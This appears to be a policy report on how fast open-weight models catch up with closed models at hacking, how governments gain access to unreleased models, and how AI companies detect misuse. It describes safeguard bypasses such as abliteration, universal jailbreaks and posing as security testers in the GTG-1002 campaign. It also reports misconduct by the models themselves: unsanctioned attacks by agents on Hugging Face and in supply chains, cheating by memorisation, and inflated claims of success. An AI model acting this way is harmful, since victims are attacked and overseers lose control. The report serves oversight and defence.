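The model's files don't include the filters on the developer's servers, and although training builds refusals into the model's parameters, users can change those parameters. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) that Anthropic used a technique called abliteration to weaken the refusals of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, which could still do most of its normal tasks. An attacker may not need to change the parameters at all. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests in one of CAISI's tests, but it never refused in ten tasks where CAISI had it build exploits as an agent.

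People get past the safeguards of closed models too. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in models from xAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A universal jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards for many kinds of request. However, the developer of a closed model can fix such a weakness for every user at once.

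### Counting the months

To measure the lag, AISI gives an open model the same tests it gave earlier closed models, finds the leading closed model with similar scores, and counts the months between the two releases. In July 2026 it published results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Both models had five attempts at each of the 70 narrow tasks.

GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of February, so AISI put the lag at four months. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt could have distorted the comparison, but both open-weight models matched the same closed models on the full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens.

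On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill needed for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going.

These two results for GLM-5.2 give AISI's headline estimate of a lag of 4 to 7 months. That estimate understates the lag for V4-Pro, which did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that was seven months older and not at the frontier. AISI has few cyber ranges like The Last Ones, so it treats their results as weaker evidence. But these ranges are closer to a whole attack than the narrow tasks are, so the longer lag matters to an official worried about ransomware.

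AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lag could have shortened in 2026 because open and closed models were both improving faster, even if open models came no closer to closed ones in ability. If the best open model always had half the time horizon of the best closed model, it would trail by one doubling time, which is 8 months at AISI's older estimate of the frontier's growth and 4.7 months at its newer one. How much of the change is due to faster progress is unclear, because the evidence that progress sped up during 2025 is weak.

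Using its own tests and ability scale, CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. Across all subjects, it judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, so the overall lag was about six months. For V4-Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated an overall lag of about eight months, while AISI estimated a lag of five months on narrow hacking tasks. Open models may be catching up faster in hacking than in general. If so, a government that tracked only overall ability would expect them to reach a given level of hacking ability later than they do.

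### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, made its model Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, though the licence is unlikely to deter ransomware groups from using the model.

The assessment was preliminary, and Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests the two institutes could run. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, so a difference of two or three points between reports means little. K3 never built a complete exploit, the benchmark's top level, while the leading US models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, according to UK AISI and CAISI.

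K3 did better on The Last Ones, averaging 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it access and tells it to attack. They added the usual cautions about this undefended range.

The institutes didn't convert these results into months, and the lag depends on which result you use. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in April, so by that measure K3 was about three months behind. By average steps completed, K3 was just above Opus 4.6, at 16, and well below the first Mythos Preview, at 22, which gives a lag of about five months. The second estimate is more reliable, because the first relies on one success in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere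 from 0.3% to 45%.

### GLM-5.3

On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Outsiders have since estimated the model's lag at four to eight months.

The shortest estimate, four months, comes from Anthropic's tests. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 56. Chance could easily explain the difference, so on this measure GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in warnings about open models. However, the result also makes Anthropic's own model look less exceptional, which is a reason to take the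 result seriously.

The lag is longer on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open model on the index, matches the scores that closed models reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 long attack scenarios from CyScenarioBench. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. In Irregular's tests, closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months. In a separate test of finding flaws planted in public code, GLM-5.3 drew on code it had memorised in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular has seen closed models do the same,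 so memorisation could make the lag look either shorter or longer than it is.

| Open model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None (below Sonnet 4.5) | Over 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
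| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones, average steps | Opus 4.6 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench, complete exploits | Mythos Preview | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index | Not named | 6 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CyScenarioBench | GPT-5.2 | 8 months |

### Why the estimates differ

In most of these comparisons, the lag is longer on multi-step attacks than on single tasks. An open model may have as much hacking knowledge as a closed one but still fail to carry out a long plan. K3 is a partial exception, since its lag on the multi-step test The Last Ones was no longer than V4-Pro's lag on the narrow tasks.

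The method is also coarse because the lag it gives can only be the age of some closed model, and leading models come out every month or two at best. After a big jump in ability, an open model may be halfway to the new closed model and still count as equal to the previous one.

AISI did no tuning for open models, which probably makes the lag look slightly longer than it is. To make sure it had installed GLM-5.2 correctly, CAISI checked that its copy could reproduce scores Z.ai had published on two science and mathematics tests. Even a careful test on release day can miss later gains, because anyone with the weights can keep training the model for hacking.

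Comparing models at equal token limits favours expensive ones. At advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy 71 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one run of Opus. If each V4-Pro run independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 71 runs would be about 97%. But if V4-Pro lacked a skill that the attack requires, all 71 would fail. Researchers at the security company XBOW think that cheap models have recently become good enough to make repeated attempts worthwhile. In *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026), XBOW's head of AI says that half a year earlier, an open model on a long task "would just get lost".

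The lag also measures only the difference in skill, because the institutes tested the leading closed models with some or all of their safeguards off. For a group that can't get past those safeguards, a less skilful open model may already be the best one available.

### From Astra to 2027

According to Help Net Security, the NCSC's Peter Haigh said in December 2026 that open models trail the frontier by 4 to 6 months, citing AISI. He concluded that capabilities comparable to Astra's will probably be openly available during 2027. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Adding 4 to 6 months to those release dates gives a range from January to mid-May 2027.

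| Assumed lag | Open match for GPT-6 Astra | Open match for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 months (NCSC) | January to March 2027 | Mid-March to mid-May 2027 |
| 8 months (GLM-5.3 on CyScenarioBench) | May 2027 | Mid-July 2027 |
| 10 months (AISI's longest for 2025) | July 2027 | Mid-September 2027 |

Every date falls in 2027. An open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra after 2027 only if the lag grew to nearly 16 months, about twice the longest 2026 estimate in the earlier table. The NCSC's forecast is therefore more likely to be right than the 4-to-6-month figure it is based on.

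It still rests on two assumptions. The first is that open models can repeat the frontier's recent jumps. AISI said in July that its results could not predict this. GLM-5.3 has since matched Mythos Preview on one test, but no open model has a published result on Zero Energy, which both Astra models solved. The second is that developers will keep publishing the weights of their best models. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by only two weeks, but a company or its government could decide to keep a more dangerous model closed. The lag would then grow even if the developer's models were as capable as before.

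Haigh also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. If he is right, people could be running models with that ability in private before the end of 2027.

### The case for open models

Some of the features of open-weight models that worry governments also help defenders. A company can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone, adapt it to its own systems, and rely on it not to change or disappear. AISI also needs access to weights for some of its safety research.

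Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated. The episode shows that an open model can be useful in an emergency, but one case isn't enough to establish whether defenders gain more than attackers.

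Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, there would have been more attacks but no catastrophe, and the world would have been more or less fine. He cited how little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. After a wave of critical flaws became public in October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. One month without visible change is weak evidence, because attacks take time and victims can rarely tell which model an intruder used. The October wave is also hard to interpret, because defenders who search their own software with AI will report more flaws too.

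Lambert's other, stronger point is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and defenders can often intervene at a later one. The maker of the wholesaler's remote-access server could use a closed model to find a flaw and publish the repair months before any open model could have found it. But attackers can use the repair to locate the flaw. Anthropic's researchers gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw, along with another known flaw. The model took eight hours, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 to combine the two into a working exploit. If the wholesaler took a week to install the repair, it would get little benefit from the maker's head start.

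## How governments get access to unreleased models and what they publish

Defenders can use the months before open models catch up only if somebody knows what the closed models can do. Anyone can download and test an open model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but officials need the developer to give them access to an unreleased closed model.

### What testers need

If a government gets access to a model before release, the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or delay the launch. The maker of the wholesaler's remote-access server may also have time to repair flaws that the model finds. But developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so testers need to see it early and also check the final version.

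Government testers need both a copy of the model without safeguards and the version that customers will get. They also need full records of what the model did, including its written reasoning if possible, so that they can spot cheating.

Running an existing test takes much less time than building a new one. A dozen parallel runs of GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy range would probably take a few days and cost about $5,000, but building the range took five months. A government that gets a model for 30 days can use the tests it already has, but it doesn't have time to design a new range for a skill it didn't expect.

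The developer doesn't want anyone to steal the model, and the testers don't want the developer to see their tasks. If the model stays on the developer's computers, the tasks have to go there too. For a classified test, the government would have to trust cleared staff and secure systems at the company, or persuade the company to put a copy of its most valuable product in a government facility. Testers also have to contain the model, as AISI's July incident showed.

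### CAISI's agreements

CAISI gets access through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in 2024, and CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. That month the Commerce Department removed without explanation the section of its website about the three new agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models.

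The agreements don't oblige developers or the rest of the government to act on what CAISI finds. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 days before the government restricted it in June, but Transformer concludes that the results had little influence on the decision.

CAISI's resources are modest too. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer estimates that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. The White House removed a new director in April after four days, his replacement resigned within months, and in November the head of NIST was still acting as director.

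### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which created a second route for the government to get access to unreleased models. The order gives the main roles to security agencies and the Treasury, and gives NIST only a consulting role. Section 3 contains all the rules on model access. The order also directs prosecutors to give priority to crimes committed with AI.

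Section 3(a) of the order requires a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't publicly define the threshold, so developers can't tell from the text whether their next model will be covered. The process measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would not be covered.

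Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, cyber security, insider threats and intellectual property. The developer and the government can then jointly choose "trusted partners" that get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

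The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to the trusted partners, although press reports often describe them as coming before public release (for example, Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). If a developer planned to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 December, the government could have it from 1 September, three months before the public. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered a week would comply with the order. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that less than two weeks earlier Trump had declined to sign a nearly identical order, whose only substantive difference was a 90-day limit.

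Under section 3(c), section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This limit applies only to section 3, so agencies can still use powers they have under other laws.

### How voluntary the review is

The government used one of those powers ten days later. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the framework, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive on 12 June that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. The non-profit says officials had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. A limited set of trusted partners got Mythos 5 back first, and the bureau lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The complaint gives only one side's account, but Forlini also reports the export controls,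 and adds that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

The advocacy group ARI says in *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* that these events created a de facto licensing scheme. The Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Davis Wright Tremaine is more cautious and asks whether officials might use early access to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions.

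The cautious version is easier to defend because the June restrictions came before the framework was complete, so they aren't evidence of what happens to a developer that declines a review. But a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products in ninety minutes may not feel free to decline.

### The dispute over the framework

On 3 August, a White House official said that the framework had been finished by its 1 August deadline. It wasn't classified, but the official said the White House wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Officials met Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies the next day to review it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that open-source developers largely missed the preview, and describes a coalition of left and right that wants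 the text published.

Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. It also wanted to know who takes part, on what terms, and under what legal authority. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold. The two sides agreed in September on a narrower list of documents, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of what it withheld:

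| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding them |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cyber information-sharing law, privileged advice |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same law, confidential business information |

The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, so its use here is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August. Officials may have classified the framework later, or it may contain a few classified passages. In the second case they would normally have to release the rest, but they claim that no part can reasonably be separated. A judge could settle the question by reading the seven pages in private.

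The index lists messages about trusted partners dated from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners for early access more than a month before they finished the framework. The government's only document on legal authority is the draft order. The index lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July under another part of the order.

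At the end of November the framework was still secret, and no court appears to have ruled on the exemptions. Congress may see the framework before the public does. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and from January their committees could subpoena it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and other technology issues. If the framework is classified, the committees may not be free to publish what they read.

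### Did CAISI stop publishing?

In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test reports. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials. In response, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, arguing that published research helps the American companies that build models and benchmarks (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

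Yet CAISI published a detailed assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July (NIST, 2026) and another of Kimi K3, jointly with UK AISI, on 23 July. Both included results for American models for comparison. Any ban in June was therefore temporary or had exceptions.

Chinese models may have been an exception, since the White House has less reason to protect Chinese companies from bad publicity. But in August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had recently stopped publishing information on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship. His letter, Khanna (2026), suggests that officials restricted some subjects while still allowing reports on hacking.

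On 8 November, Associated Press reported that the centre, by then called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. That claim is too broad if it includes guidance, but more plausible for test results. CAISSI had helped write the practices for AI control incidents that came out on 16 October, as National Law Review describes, and it released its draft on uplift trials on 24 November. Such guidance can help a company design its own tests, but a hospital can't use it to find out how well the latest American model can break into a network. For that information, outsiders have had to rely mainly on AISI and the developers.

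Political control could also affect what CAISI publishes. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others hope the arrangement will bring the centre more influence and money.

### Britain, the EU and the American states

AISI has no legal power to demand a model either, but it publishes far more. Its reports on cyber ranges include success rates, costs and mistakes such as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy, though it keeps many of the tasks private. It has published findings that embarrass companies it depends on for access, including GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned supply-chain attacks. This is some evidence that relying on voluntary access hasn't stopped AISI from publishing unflattering results, although outsiders can't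 see what it agreed to leave out.

Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered, but none that CAISI did. CAISI may have passed some on privately.

British access depends partly on American policy, because most of the leading closed models are American. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the secret framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework can't be a complete ban in practice, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November with its safeguards off, but it could still impose delays or conditions.

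The EU can compel developers to give it access to their models. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents from a developer, and Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate a model if the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

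These powers are less useful for seeing a model early, because the Act applies to models that developers place on the EU market, and a company can postpone its European launch. Article 92 also provides for investigations but not for a routine test before every release. Compulsory access doesn't guarantee a public report either, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets. The EU has a stronger right to examine a model than Britain does, but AISI may see the model sooner and tell the public more.

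American states rely on disclosure and audits. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish their safety procedures and, when they release a new model, to summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. An audit law also requires an outsider to check whether a company follows its procedures. But an auditor may confirm that the company ran its hacking tests without judging whether the token budget was large enough or the scaffold good enough. An audit is more useful if the auditor can run the model instead of only reading about it.

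Congress is also considering federal rules. The proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Lau and colleagues report that a revised version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override only state laws that are less strict.

### What should stay secret

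Governments have good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. Publishing them could contaminate the next model's training data. It could also reveal a software flaw that nobody has fixed, or an attack method that criminals could copy.

Officials can sometimes publish a conclusion without the details. On 2 December, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and didn't name the affected systems. Withholding the names avoids showing attackers where to look, but it also prevents a bank from checking the agencies' reassurance.

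Deciding whether to publish the threshold for a covered model is harder. A developer that knew the exact score could adjust its model to finish just below it, but developers can't plan releases if they know nothing about the threshold. Tech Policy Press proposes keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, that would tell developers whether to expect a review. The EU's AI Act already does something similar by presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Such a screen will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but a company can apply it without a security clearance.

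The case for hiding the procedure is much weaker. Knowing how long a review lasts or who can appeal wouldn't help a model pass a hacking test. Officials could remove any sensitive details from the framework's seven pages. Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that excluded companies can't find out why they were left out. Secrecy also favours the large developers that have read the rules over smaller ones that haven't.

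The government could publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners without naming the partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that NIST do this. The names are more sensitive than the criteria, because the government says it derived them from confidential customer lists and because thieves would like to know who has early access to a powerful hacking model.

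The federation is also concerned that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Even careful designers make mistakes, as the router error in Zero Energy showed. A mistake in the NSA's benchmark could subject a harmless model to a review or let a dangerous one avoid it, and outside scientists would have no chance to notice.

The federation suggests using federally funded research centres as assessors, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and one run by MITRE. They have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers, so they could examine a classified benchmark without publishing it. They would be less independent of the government, since they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

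## What AI companies see on their own services

Hacking tests can't identify attackers, but when an attacker uses a closed model, the best evidence is often in the developer's records. If the group attacking the food wholesaler uses such a model, the developer may have its email address, its payment details, its instructions and the output of every command its agent ran. But the group is hard to pick out from a huge number of customers doing ordinary work. If the group instead runs an open-weight model privately, the developer has none of these records.

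### From sign-up to ban

Checks start when someone opens an account and the company sees their email address, payment method and internet address. OpenAI (2025) described a ChatGPT account whose email address had also reportedly sent phishing messages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through other people's homes. Many honest customers also use virtual cards or hide their location, so these signals are better for deciding which accounts to watch than which to close.

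Once the customer starts using the model, automated classifiers examine the requests and replies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, compares several designs. A company can ask a language model whether a request looks malicious, which is easy to set up but slow and expensive at high volume. It can train a dedicated model on labelled examples to estimate the probability of harm. Or it can use a linear probe, a very cheap classifier that checks the main model's internal activity for signs of, say, ransomware before the answer is finished. Probes usually need retraining for each new model.

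Depending on the score, the company lets the request through, blocks it or marks it for later attention. On its most capable models, Anthropic blocks requests for help with ransomware or mass data theft as they arrive, according to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). The model itself may also refuse. In tests designed to get around refusals, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some attempts still succeed, but someone who keeps trying leaves a record of refused requests.

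A system can detect that trail only if it looks at more than one conversation. Asking about the wholesaler's email format or its brand of remote-access server is harmless, and so is requesting a script that copies a database. But if one new account makes all three requests in an afternoon, together they are much more suspicious than any one alone. OpenAI says that it gives its monitoring systems more context for accounts it considers higher risk, and that the model refuses a wider range of requests from those accounts.

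People then investigate the most worrying accounts, often with evidence from outside the service. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) connects a set of accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. An investigation can also begin with a tip, as when Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after outside researchers alerted it.

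If the investigators conclude that an account belongs to an attacker, the company bans it and looks for others run by the same people. Timing is awkward, because an immediate ban may protect the next victim, while a few more days of watching may reveal more accounts and more victims. A ban also stops only the account. After Anthropic closed the pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, which it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. (Anthropic says Alibaba was copying Claude's reasoning to train its own models, not hacking.)

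Finally, the company may warn victims, the authorities and other AI companies, within legal limits on disclosure. A warning could help the wholesaler more than the ban, because intruders who already have an administrator's password can continue without the model.

Agents that attack without instructions need a different kind of monitoring, because the customer has done nothing wrong and the account looks normal. For Astra, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that seems unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then be able to review the action. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public service in July 2026 would have prevented its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. If so, the weakness was that OpenAI hadn't applied equivalent protection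 to its own evaluation.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case of such detection began in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group the company calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

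The operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to widely available security-testing tools. Their own software divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. The individual tasks looked legitimate, and Claude lacked the context that would have shown their purpose.

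After a human operator chose a target, Claude mapped its systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits and tried stolen passwords on other machines. It also sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours, from the first scan to exploring the network from inside, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

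Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the volume, speed and pattern of requests but doesn't explain what the percentage counts. Measured by time, the human share in the two examples was between 1% and 14%, a lower range than the 10 to 20% that Anthropic's estimate implies. Neither example includes the time people spent building the attack software. People also chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to attacking, and decided which data to take, so the attack would have stopped without them.

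Anthropic says the sustained nature of the activity eventually triggered detection, but it doesn't specify the signal or say when the campaign started. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, with several operations per second, which is faster than a person could type commands. The case shows that Anthropic's monitoring can catch such an attack, but outsiders can't tell how long the campaign ran before Anthropic noticed it.

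Claude's output often exaggerated its success. It listed passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. This slowed the attackers, who had to check everything. Investigators also can't treat output describing a server takeover as proof that it happened, and only the victim's own systems may be able to show whether it did.

Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It published its account about two months after the first detection, leaving out much of what security researchers normally expect. The account contains no internet addresses, domain names, digital fingerprints of files or other technical indicators that another organisation could search for in its own records. It also doesn't name the victims or give the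 evidence that the Chinese state was involved. Anthropic may have shared some of this privately, but the public has to take its word about who the attackers were and how independently the model worked.

Indicators might have helped less than usual in this case. The group mostly used common open-source tools, so a fingerprint of those tools would also match the wholesaler's own security tester. The internet addresses would have been more useful. Anthropic's 2026 report does include indicators for some of its cases.

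### What the 2026 reports add

At Anthropic, Guru and colleagues have since studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, matching what the users did to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. In 69% of the accounts, users had the model help build tools for an attack, mostly malware. Users of only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, although tests on AISI's cyber ranges show that models can do this.

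The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Because the points are added, an account can score high without a known victim, so the score doesn't estimate the chance that an attack succeeds. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. GTG-1002 scored 100 even though it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. Unlike those users, it had software that joined the techniques into a whole attack, so a monitoring system that only counts techniques would have missed how serious the threat was.

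In September 2026, Anthropic published five more detailed hacking cases:

| Anthropic's label | Who it believes was responsible | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian state-linked spies | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Data of about 200 organisations taken through one software provider, among other breaches |
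| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 entered |

Anthropic argues that investigators can no longer treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of state involvement, as they often have, because a lone activist and a spy service now run similar operations. The attacks mostly used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched software. The main change was that they needed less human labour. One ShinyHunters affiliate used AI agents to collect login tokens for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, and the agents did nearly all the work. The Russian group had agents check whether security products had detected its malware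 and rebuild it if they had, which weakens any defence that relies on recognising known files.

All of these attackers used Anthropic's less capable models. The company found no malicious hacking on Claude Fable or Mythos, which it attributes to their stronger safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, but access to Mythos was also limited, and monitoring can miss misuse. The harm Anthropic saw in 2026 came from models well behind those that did best in government tests, so officials can't conclude from these cases how much damage criminals would do with the newest models.

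OpenAI's public reports from 2026 are less informative about hacking. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, cover scams, the targeting of individuals and covert propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), from June, covers two Chinese propaganda campaigns, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a fake research institute. OpenAI's report from the previous autumn, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), is a better source on malicious software. In it, OpenAI said that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024, and that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from it.

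OpenAI may catch fewer hackers than Anthropic does, or may choose to write about other things, so we can't conclude from the published cases that hackers prefer Claude. OpenAI's published cases are certainly a small part of its enforcement. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the company acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week just to stop others from copying its models.

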